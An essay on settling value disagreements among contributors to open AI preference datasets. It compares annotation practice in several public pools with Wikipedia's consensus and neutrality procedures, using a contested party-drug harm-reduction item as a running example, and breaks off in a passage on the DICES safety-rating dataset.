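# Settling disagreements over good and safe answers in open alignment datasets: what Wikipedia's dispute rules can offer

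## Open preference pools and how Wikipedia settles disputes

An open preference pool is a public dataset in which many people record which of several AI responses to the same prompt they find better or safer. Developers train AI assistants on these judgments because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as tact, can't be checked against an answer key. Contributors often disagree, sometimes because one of them has misread the question and sometimes because they hold different values and would defend their choices. When the disagreement is over values, whoever runs the pool has to decide what to do with the item.

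Wikipedia's volunteer editors have faced a similar problem since 2001. They write about subjects such as abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict with people who disagree with them, and they have built public procedures for settling what an article should say. Researchers have studied those procedures at length. But the editors write encyclopedia articles rather than judge AI answers, so we won't know whether their procedures work for preference pools until someone tries them on a dataset.

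Suppose a user who intends to take a party drug asks how to lower the risk. Response A declines and gives a helpline. Response B gives general harm-reduction advice, which makes drug use less dangerous without insisting that the person abstain. Eleven contributors compare the two responses. Six prefer A and five prefer B, and two of the eleven also say they are unsure. The prompt and its two responses form a contested item. Each contributor's judgment is an individual label, and A is the majority label.

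### From a label to a model's behaviour

The simplest preference label consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which one the contributor chose. Developers collect these choices because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on training with human feedback. The form of the question affects the ratings. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. An early one at the AI company Anthropic had eight points and no middle, so an unsure contributor had to favor one response. Lambert notes that nearly everyone reduces the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

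The next step is a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Most developers connect scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The developer trains the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log P over all the choices in the dataset.

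Taken alone, the drug item's eleven individual labels pull the probability that A is preferred towards 6/11, which is a lead for A of ln(6/5), or 0.18 points, close to a tie. If the pool stores only the majority label, the data for this item contain a single choice, A, and every increase in A's lead improves the fit. Only the other items and the limits of the training procedure then keep A's score from rising further. This difference follows from the formula, and experiments would have to show what models do with pooled labels in practice.

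The developer then trains the assistant by reinforcement learning: the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more frequent. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's early assistants this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For labels about helpfulness, they found that the scores predicted real choices at close to the rate the formula implies. The prediction holds for people like those who supplied the labels, but it may not hold for others.

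One label among more than a hundred thousand changes a reward model very little, but a contested label still matters because reward models generalise. What a model learns from the party-drug question also affects its scores for questions about leftover painkillers or fasting, for which a developer may have no labels. The drug question also involves a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues found that models are sensitive to how training balances the two. By shifting that balance, they could produce models that avoided delicate subjects almost entirely or models that nearly always engaged with them. Reward models that learned mainly one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other.

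The same people also contribute repeatedly. At one stage of that project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. Someone contributing at that rate with a settled view on drugs would apply it to every drug question they saw, and the reward model would learn the view as a pattern.

### Four open pools

Very few developers release human preference data together with the method they used to collect it. The makers of four pools that were released treated disagreement differently. Bai and colleagues produced Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) released data from a volunteer project in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought disagreement across countries in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) presented the most recent pool, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism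 In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which is also the source of the counts for Anthropic's data below.

| Pool | Described by | Size | Contributors | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-and-harmless data, 2022 | Bai and colleagues | 169,352 comparisons | 115, paid | 1 |
| OpenAssistant Conversations, 2023 | Kilcher and colleagues | 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 461,292 quality ratings | over 13,500 volunteers | 3 for a ranking |
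| PRISM, 2024 | Kirk and colleagues | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 scored responses | 1,500 in or from 75 countries, paid | 1 |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 233,319 comparisons, 66% not in English | 3,603 in five countries, paid | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The first three pools are now dated. Contributors to Anthropic's data and to PRISM judged models nobody would choose today, and OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies that other volunteers had written for the assistant. Researchers still use these older pools. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, analysed Anthropic's data alongside Community Alignment. It found that factual questions dominated Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment had relatively more moral and interpersonal content. A procedure for value disputes would therefore apply more often in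 Community Alignment.

Bai and colleagues gave Anthropic's contributors no definition of "helpful" or "harmless" and let them follow their own intuitions. For the harm data, roughly a quarter of the comparisons, they asked contributors to provoke the model and pick the worse response. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) call this a descriptive approach, in which designers invite many readings of a word. Prescriptive designers instead write detailed guidelines and treat departures from them as noise. Yet the pool preserves hardly any of this variety, because only one person judged each item. When Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 samples, they found agreement of only about 63%, which they called poor. They did not filter contributors by agreement, so the data presumably contain a good deal of disagreement that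 users of the pool cannot identify.

The drug item would have entered that pool as one label. A contributor drawn at random from the eleven would have had a 55% chance of choosing A, and the record would not have shown that the split was close. An unsure contributor's label might have been left out, because Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the person expressed only the weakest available preference. Applied to all eleven, that rule could turn the 6–5 split in favor of A into 6–3, 5–4 or a 4–5 win for B, depending on which side the two unsure contributors had leaned to.

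OpenAssistant was the most prescriptive of the four, and the only one open to any volunteer. Its guidelines ran to several pages, anyone could propose changes to them on the code-sharing site GitHub, and volunteer moderators reviewed flagged messages and could delete them at their discretion. Contributors were to rank replies by the guidelines and leave their personal beliefs aside. That instruction would not have helped much on the drug item. Kilcher and colleagues wanted replies to warn about dangerous activities rather than refuse wholesale, but they also wanted the assistant to discourage and deny requests for illegal content. A contributor could cite the first aim to support B and the second to support A.

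Three contributors ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method by Nicolaus Tideman known as ranked pairs. The method works on pairs of replies:

1. For every pair, count how many contributors put one reply above the other.
2. Sort the results from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Accept them in that order, skipping any result that would close a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A).
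4. Read the final ranking off the accepted results.

With only two replies, this is a plain majority vote, and a 2–1 split produces the same ranking as 3–0. Kilcher and colleagues describe the merged result as a consensus opinion, although annotators don't have to persuade each other to produce it. For the drug item, the outcome would depend heavily on which annotators ranked it. There are 165 ways to draw three people from the eleven, and B comes first in 70 of them (42%). The annotators were also far from a cross-section of users, as 89.1% identified as male and their median age was 26.

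In PRISM, as in Anthropic's data, one person judged each item, but Kirk and colleagues also recorded information about that person. Participants filled in a survey about their background and values, then held conversations with language models, mostly on subjects that mattered to them or divided people where they lived. They scored each response on a sliding scale, recorded as a number from 1 to 100, without guidelines on what makes a response good. Every score links to a pseudonymous profile, so researchers can check whether religious and secular participants reward different answers. They cannot compare how two people judged the same pair of responses, because each participant wrote their own prompts.

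Community Alignment closes that gap for 2,582 prompts, each with at least ten annotators. It also includes the annotator's written reason for 44% of the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that contributors can only disagree over responses that differ, and that language models produce very similar ones by default. In a survey of 15,000 people and a test of 21 models, the models' English answers matched only 41% of the human preferences on two broad dimensions of values. The researchers therefore asked a single model for four responses that "represent diverse values". If the eleven contributors had seen two polite refusals instead of A and B, their dispute about drug advice would not have shown up.

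The newer practice of keeping individual labels is spreading slowly. NVIDIA first released its HelpSteer2 dataset with only the mean scores of five annotators, and later added the individual annotations. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges other pools to do the same. That would show users where contributors disagree, but it wouldn't settle who decides what the disagreement means.

### Proposals for a shared pool

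Bai and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers' common sense define good behaviour. This was enough for testing a training method, but they said that researchers alone should not decide how deployed systems should behave. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a high-quality preference dataset as a public good. A new governance structure would give a wider set of people a say in how the organisation created and curated the data. Private companies now make such decisions out of public view and give power to people with a financial interest. Developers could use the dataset for training and evaluation, and it might in time set standards of behaviour. Bai and colleagues also wanted alignment data kept apart from commercial data and shared openly.

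They offered this as speculation and did not specify how such an organisation would be governed. It would soon face disputes like the drug item, and "a wider set of people" is no guide to whether a six-to-five majority is enough.

Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and 18 colleagues (2025) returned to the idea three years later in *The future of open human feedback*. Frontier laboratories still collected most human feedback and kept it to themselves. The team looked for practices to copy from open-source software, citizen science and peer production, the family of volunteer projects to which Wikipedia belongs. Their plan centres on feedback loops that benefit both sides. Users improve a specialised model they care about, and their feedback also goes into a general open pool. These loops are meant to give people a reason to contribute, which any pool needs before it can have disputes to settle.

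### Wikipedia's ladder, and what pools have taken from it

Editors who disagree about an article start on its talk page, a public page for discussing the article. If two editors cannot agree, they can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion. A harder question can go to a request for comment (RfC), a discussion publicised to bring in uninvolved editors. A closer, an editor who took no part in the discussion, may then read the arguments and state the outcome with reasons. Disputes about people's conduct can end at the Arbitration Committee (ArbCom), an elected panel whose rulings are binding. The last step is written policy, where the community records settled answers that editors can cite in the next dispute.

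Wikipedia decides content by consensus, which depends on the strength of the arguments under the site's policies, not on a count of votes. By that standard, a 6–5 split would not settle how to label the drug item. Wikipedia's editors must eventually choose one version because an article shows only one text at a time. A pool can store a documented disagreement, which consists of all eleven labels and the reasons behind them. It can also add a primary label, the single judgment its community adopts after discussion.

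As of 2026, no open preference pool is known to have adopted Wikipedia's full series of steps for settling disputes, though several have one or two of them. OpenAssistant had moderators and guidelines that contributors could help revise. Community Alignment includes annotators' written reasons for their choices, which Zhang and colleagues mainly propose using in training.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) went further towards turning disagreement into rules. The company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank responses to value-laden prompts and explain their rankings, then compared the results with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Where the two differed, staff or a reasoning model drafted changes. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. It published the dataset and acknowledged that it had not taken the final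 proposals back to the participants. Wikipedia requires whoever closes a discussion to be uninvolved in it, whereas OpenAI judged the proposed changes to its own rules.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a second dataset from the same study, *CoVal*. It contains about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. One version keeps criteria that conflict. For example, on a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for Islamic context. The other version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and the researchers say it often reflects the group's dominant views. Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so the two people who disagreed about religion could not respond to each other.

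The closest precedent is *Wikibench* (2024), a tool built for Wikipedia. Editors label Wikipedia edits individually, discuss the ones they disagree about on a talk page, and settle on a primary label while the individual labels remain visible. Participants liked the arrangement, and some sought out the edits with the most disagreement. This is good evidence that volunteers will discuss labels when a tool makes it easy. But the editors already shared Wikipedia's policies, and the eleven contributors to the drug item have no such policies to appeal to.

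## Deciding what counts as a reason when there is no source to cite

Wikipedia's editors can finish an article on abortion without agreeing on whether abortion is wrong, because the site's policies require them to determine only what reliable sources say about it and how prominent each view is in those sources. The main objection to borrowing Wikipedia's procedures is that contributors to a preference pool have no comparable sources to consult.

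### How sources settle arguments on Wikipedia

Wikipedia combines three policies. Verifiability requires a reliable published source for what an article states. The ban on original research excludes conclusions that editors reached themselves. The neutral point of view policy requires editors to attribute opinions to the people who hold them. An editor can't write that someone was the best player in baseball, but can report which commentators thought so or give his batting average.

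Each view also gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, a rule known as due weight. The article on the Earth doesn't mention modern belief in a flat Earth because only a tiny minority holds it. The number of editors who hold a view doesn't affect how much space it gets, and editors cannot set neutrality aside even by a unanimous vote.

An early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy gave a practical reason for presenting each view fairly and endorsing none. The project would attract people of nearly every opinion, and agreeing to this approach could spare them endless edit wars, in which editors keep undoing each other's changes. Britta Gustafson, an editor since the site's first year, writes in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) that when someone disputes a passage, due weight pushes editors to look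 for more and better sources, which strengthens the article. This is one committed editor's account, but it explains how argument can make progress on Wikipedia, because an editor who wants to win has to find something the others can check.

### The objection, premise by premise

The eleven contributors to the drug item have nothing comparable to find. The objection runs as follows:

1. Wikipedia's editors can settle disputes over values because policy replaces "Which view is right?" with "Which views have reliable sources published, and how prominently?"
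2. The replacement question has an answer outside the editors' own opinions, so they can judge an argument by how well it fits that answer.
3. A preference label has no source behind it. "A is better than B" does not report anything that anyone has published.
4. A label has to pick a side, while an article can attribute both.
5. Contributors who disagree over values therefore share no standard for a strong argument. Their discussion will end in a vote, or in victory for whoever keeps arguing longest.

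The claim about picking sides matters less than it seems, because editors sometimes have to pick a side too, most obviously when they title an article. Policy discourages double titles such as "Derry/Londonderry", although each name offends some readers, and editors may choose a name that some people consider biased if reliable sources use it widely. They can make that choice because they have outside evidence, so the objection rests mainly on the claim that labels have no sources.

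That claim is only partly true. Response B gives advice about drugs, and sources can show whether that advice is accurate. If B understated the danger of mixing two substances, a contributor could cite a toxicology reference and expect the others to give way. Sources can't settle whether an assistant should help someone do something risky and probably illegal. Contributors could cite ethicists or medical bodies on that question too, but Wikipedia's due weight rule uses a view's prominence in print to decide how much space it deserves, not whether it is correct. A pool that let the most published position win would be misusing that rule.

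### A written specification in place of policy

One reply is that the pool can supply the missing text by adopting a specification, a document that sets out how an assistant should behave. Contributors would judge which response fits the document better, and they could quote passages from it to each other as Wikipedia's editors quote policy.

A pool would not have to write this document from scratch. OpenAI placed its Model Spec in the public domain in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), so anyone may copy and change it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that bind the model whatever users or developers want, and a larger set of defaults that apply until someone asks for something else. The Spec also pairs good and bad responses to difficult prompts. In one pair, where a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant response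 starts on the plan, and the violating one first makes the user think about whether the business is ethical. A contributor who dislikes the tobacco trade can still see which response complies.

OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model would not remove the need for such a text. Unlike mathematical problems, "helpful and safe" has no objective criteria for success that everyone accepts, and intelligence alone doesn't show which trade-off to make. The company also reports that its staff often reached real agreement once they had written down a trade-off precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. That is encouraging for a pool, though they work for the same company and had a product to release.

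The drug item shows the limits of a specification. A contributor who prefers B could cite OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the company promises that people will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its consumer products. A contributor who prefers A could cite the hard rules, which OpenAI describes as mostly prohibitions, including on behavior that could contribute to direct physical harm or break the law. The two would then have to argue about whether the promise counts, because it is a commitment by the company rather than an instruction to the model. OpenAssistant's volunteers faced a similar conflict in their guidelines. A community can add interpretations as cases arise, as Wikipedia's has done for years, but someone has to decide each one.

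People also have to concede more to accept a specification than to accept the neutrality policy. Opponents on abortion can both agree to have their views reported fairly without conceding anything about abortion. But a specification for assistants has to define when caution outranks a user's wishes, and a contributor who rejects that ranking has no reason to be persuaded by an argument based on it. The pool could require contributors to accept the specification, and they could probably apply it even if they disagreed with it, as civil servants do. Their labels would then show how they interpret the specification rather than what they value.

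Contributors might instead write criteria for each prompt, as they did for the CoVal dataset. Hitzig and colleagues tested how well such criteria predict choices by showing 982 people three responses to each of 140 prompts from the dataset: the one that the original participants had ranked highest, a rewrite guided by the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only to be clearer and more helpful. They also scored every response against the criteria. People chose the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the group's average ranking. Many of the differences between responses were probably slight, because the three had a common origin. Even so, the criteria predicted the group's average ranking better than individual choices, and disagreements over contested items are between individuals.

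Having a rule also doesn't guarantee applying it the way its community does. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), a study from the University of Michigan, tested language models on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. When given a set of edits split evenly between biased and neutral, the models told them apart with only 64% accuracy. Some models labeled too many edits as biased and others too few. The models did better at repairing biased text. They removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes unrelated to neutrality, such as grammar corrections.

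Crowdworkers nonetheless rated the models' rewrites as more neutral than the editors' (70%) and more fluent (61%). A pool that wants a model to apply its rules, or to check whether contributors have applied them, would face the same discrepancy. These models would pass a test based on the public's opinion but do much worse on one based on experienced editors' decisions. The pool has to choose whose reading of the rule is correct before it can measure anyone's accuracy.

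The models in that study are well out of date. Later tests have used developers' specifications instead of Wikipedia's policy. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution for its models. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules and did worse on some sensitive ones, including those on political manipulation and regulated advice. OpenAI has since reported broad improvement across successive models, though it attributes a small part of this to judging older models by newer rules. These results measure how well models follow rules in their own answers. They don't show whether current models can recognise a biased edit or judge a dispute between two contributors who read a rule differently.

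### Responses that report several views

Another reply is to make the response itself neutral, so that it presents the whole range of reasonable views on a question, as a neutral Wikipedia article does. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. Contributors with opposing values could all prefer such a response, and then the pool would have no dispute to settle.

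People who request information often seem to want answers that present both sides. When CoVal's participants considered whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, they gave positive average ratings to criteria that called for arguments on both sides and a negative average rating to one that called for a clear, one-sided stance. OpenAI takes a similar position in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), where it commits to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control.

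An assistant still needs a way to tell which views are reasonable and how much room each deserves. Wikipedia's editors judge this from the sources, and a policy against false balance stops them from treating a fringe claim as equal to established science. Contributors who rank two balanced responses have to make that judgment themselves. An answer could also become far too long if it satisfied every criterion in the fuller version of CoVal, as Hitzig and colleagues note.

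The reply fails when the choice is between helping and refusing. In another CoVal prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants approved of two criteria, one for stating a clear moral objection and one for keeping a neutral tone without scolding. A careful writer might satisfy both. Participants disapproved of a third, under which the assistant would comply as long as its guidance stayed within the law. No wording can reconcile that criterion with a refusal, because the response either contains a method for excluding women or does not.

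The drug item has the same structure. Suppose a response C explains that some people favor harm-reduction advice while others think an assistant should not give it. If C then gives the advice, the contributors who wanted a refusal lose. If it only describes the debate, the user doesn't get the advice, and the contributors who wanted B lose. C could instead discourage use, list the most serious dangers and add the helpline. More of the eleven might accept this compromise, but a contributor could still reasonably object to its terms.

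Giving the user control doesn't help much here either. An assistant can ask whether someone wants a balanced overview or a persuasive essay and write what they choose. But the person asking about the party drug has already made clear what they want, and the contributors disagree about whether the assistant should provide it.

### What contributors are there to do

Neither reply explains why a developer should listen to contributors at all. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers three possible reasons for listening to annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses preference pools. Annotators might *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They might supply *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they might hold *authority*, meaning that their decision binds the designers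 because of who the annotators are, even if the designers think it is mistaken.

Coyne works out what each role implies for choosing annotators, instructing them, checking their work and combining their labels. The table adds one further step that disputes need. Its last two columns are inferences from Coyne's account, and no one has tested them with a pool of annotators.

| Role | Question for the contributor | What counts as a reason | What settles a dispute |
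|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response would the designers want? | The specification and the designers' earlier decisions | A ruling by the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this response accurate? | Published sources and relevant expertise | The better-supported answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | What do people in this community think? | Survey data and knowledge of the community | A representative sample, with the split left visible |
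| Authority | What should the assistant do? | Anything the members consider relevant | A vote or another procedure fixed in advance |

Under extension, the 6–5 split on the drug item shows only that some contributors misjudged what the designers want, and the designers can overrule all eleven. OpenAI's team for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from 2022, said openly that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. Coyne reports that the team preferred labelers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. This preference makes sense under extension but would be indefensible if the labelers were supposed to represent the public.

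When contributors give evidence about a fact, the size of the majority carries information, and a short calculation shows how much. Assume that each contributor has a 60% chance of being right, that they judge independently, and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. The odds that the majority is right are then

(0.6 / 0.4)^lead

where the lead is the number of votes separating the two answers. A 6–5 split has a lead of one, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that the majority is right. One contributor alone would have been just as informative. An 11–0 vote would give almost 99%. On a factual question, a close vote is therefore a reason to go and find a source, as a Wikipedia editor would.

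When the evidence is about a community's views, the split is the finding, so Coyne recommends recording a proportion instead of a single winner. A larger and more representative sample can correct a poll in a way that better arguments cannot. If the eleven had been a random sample of some population, that population's true support for A could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 79%.

Annotators must meet the strictest conditions when they act as an authority. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a small legislature and finds it implausible that people gain such power just by labelling data. The group would have to be randomly selected from the population or representative of it, and the designers would have to agree, at least implicitly, to be bound by its decisions. Majority rule is then a sensible default, particularly if people who lose on one question have a chance to win on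 others. Self-selected volunteers like OpenAssistant's don't meet the first condition. Improving the discussion procedure can't settle who else could have standing to decide, because that is a question about participation.

Wikipedia's editors fit the evidence role best, because they provide evidence about what reliable sources say. Their numbers carry no weight, since nobody elected them to decide what is true. This would explain why judging consensus by the strength of arguments works for them, and it suggests that the procedure will transfer most easily to the factual parts of a contested item. On a question of authority, where the voters have the right to decide, a closer (the person who judges the outcome) who set aside a fair vote because the losing side argued better would be taking that decision away from them.

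Pools often don't specify the annotators' role. Coyne notes that annotators who are told only that responses should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own convictions, and suggests that this may partly explain why they so often disagree. Some of the six who chose A may personally favor harm reduction but have assumed that a company would want a refusal. Coyne also finds designs that undermine their own aims. Bai and colleagues relied on crowdworkers' independent judgment, yet discussed hard cases with the crowdworkers in a chat channel. These discussions probably helped the work, but they also mixed the researchers' opinions into the evidence.

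Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. For the drug item, the accuracy of B's advice is a question of fact, and the warmth of A's refusal is a question of style that the designers can decide. Whether to help at all resembles one of Coyne's examples, in which a model must either say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election has a factual answer, but Coyne assigns the decision about refusing to authority because it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Coyne accepts either extension or authority, but not evidence, where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard exists. Extension at least leaves the developer clearly responsible for any harm.

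A contributor who believes that helping with drug use is objectively wrong will not accept this sorting, because to them the question has a correct answer and should not be put to a vote. Even after the item is divided, someone must still decide how much accuracy, tone and willingness to help each count towards the overall preference. Coyne acknowledges this and answers that the choice of weights is itself a matter for extension, evidence or authority. The argument is conceptual, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions change what annotators do. The people running a pool could still apply it with little effort by telling contributors which question they are answering.

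### OpenAI's public consultation

In its collective alignment exercise of August 2025, OpenAI collected public preferences but kept the final decision. The participants, about a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 prompts and judged four example responses to each. They never read the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared their views with it by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

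People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the figure depends on the ranker. A different model could interpret the same sentence in the Model Spec differently, and this one had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

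OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into proposed rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the manual version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher worked out that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But the manual method would be hard to extend to a much larger group, because a researcher can read only so many responses.

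The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the announcement, lists three of the outcomes:

- **Adopted:** a clearer rule that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, provided that the content does not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.
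- **Not adopted:** political content tailored to particular audiences, which many participants favored. OpenAI cited the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported. It fitted OpenAI's existing intentions, but the company wanted to develop safeguards first.

In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public preferences but had no authority. A pool that consults people in this way should tell them so. Coyne warns that a developer that presents annotators as decision-makers while keeping control can appear to give up responsibility it still has.

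OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content also shows a kind of reason that needs no source. Someone comparing two persuasive messages sees only those messages, whereas OpenAI was considering what would happen if its model wrote them for millions of people. Contributors to the drug item could likewise ask each other what would happen if many people received each answer. Both B's advice and A's refusal would reach people already determined to take the drug and people still undecided. The contributors may still disagree about how to weigh the effects, but they can look for evidence on how large each group is and what its members do next.

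OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. An earlier project with OpenAI funding, *Democratic Fine-Tuning*, had taken on divisive questions directly. *OpenAI x DFT* describes how 500 people, sampled to represent the US population, considered cases such as whether and how a chatbot should respond to a user who requests abortion advice. The organisers gathered the moral intuitions behind people's answers, looked for the "wisest" of them and compiled the results into what they called a moral graph. They reported that the process had bridging effects. This suggests that people can discuss each other's reasons on a subject like abortion without a published source to settle the matter, though participants who disagree about abortion may also disagree about which intuitions are wise.

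## Telling mistakes and unclear questions from real differences of value

The six contributors who preferred that the assistant refuse the party-drug question may agree with the other five about drugs. One may have clicked the wrong button, and another may have wrongly believed that the advice in B understated a danger. The prompt doesn't give the user's age, so a third may have pictured a fifteen-year-old. But a contributor who thinks an assistant should never help with drug use, even if the user is an adult and the advice is accurate, does differ from the five over values.

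Some disagreements come from mistakes, which need correcting, and others from unclear prompts or guidelines, which need rewriting so that everyone answers the same question. The disagreements that remain after both repairs are differences of value, and only these need adjudication. If volunteers in a pool skip this sorting, they will waste time debating misclicks or, if they treat dissent as error, delete sincere views from the record.

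*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise and signal. Noise comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and errors by participants or administrators, and researchers can generally remove it by fixing the mistake or the task. Signal comes from questions that people can answer only by drawing on their own beliefs and experience. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) counts a label as an error when the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as a misunderstood instruction, so two contributors can choose the same label and only one be in error. The labels alone don't show which one, so a dataset also needs to record contributors' reasons.

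### How common each cause is

Most disagreement in preference data seems to have little to do with deep values. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, a different team from the makers of Community Alignment), examined two datasets. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four annotators compared each pair. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. They found that 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

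The team then read samples of the diverging pairs and listed ten causes. One pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Which sensible reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How long and detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
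| Style | Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much expertise to expect of the user | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether safety is a good reason to refuse | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
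| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults | Whether a response is wrong, or how much that matters | 14% | 24% |

The drug item would fall under both "safety" and "comply or refuse". Safety was a cause in 16% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, or about 6% of the whole dataset (roughly 600 pairs). That would give a volunteer panel plenty to do, but most contested items don't need a panel. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. The pool can record that people differ, or its designers can set a house style. In a pair from HelpSteer2, the user tells the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduces itself as a server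 and the other prints a command prompt. A clearer request would probably settle that disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their method probably favors that conclusion somewhat, because they looked for causes in the prompts and responses. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a sensible reason for a split that came from a careless click. Even the researchers who wrote the list of causes agreed only moderately on how to apply it. When three of them classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pool should therefore expect arguments about the sorting as well.

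Some labels may not express an opinion at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of research in which people answered questions without holding a view, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so they would not cancel out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A 6–5 majority flips if just one person on the winning side changes their answer. Before anyone argues over the drug item, the pool could show it again to the same eleven people a few weeks later and see who chooses differently.

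A forced choice can also make contributors appear to disagree when they don't. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that aggregation can reduce several acceptable answers to one selected target. Some contributors who chose A may also find B acceptable and only slightly prefer A. A pool can find out by asking each of them whether they would accept the other response.

### Safety ratings that differ between groups

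Random mistakes shouldn't depend on people's backgrounds, so a pattern across groups of raters is evidence that a disagreement involves more than carelessness. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings that would show such patterns, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the part of the dataset with the most balanced raters, they recruited 123 people in the United States across racial, ethnic and age groups. Each person judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations, whereas most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation.

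Each rater answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the overall verdict "unsafe". The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 36,400 verdicts from the other 104, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

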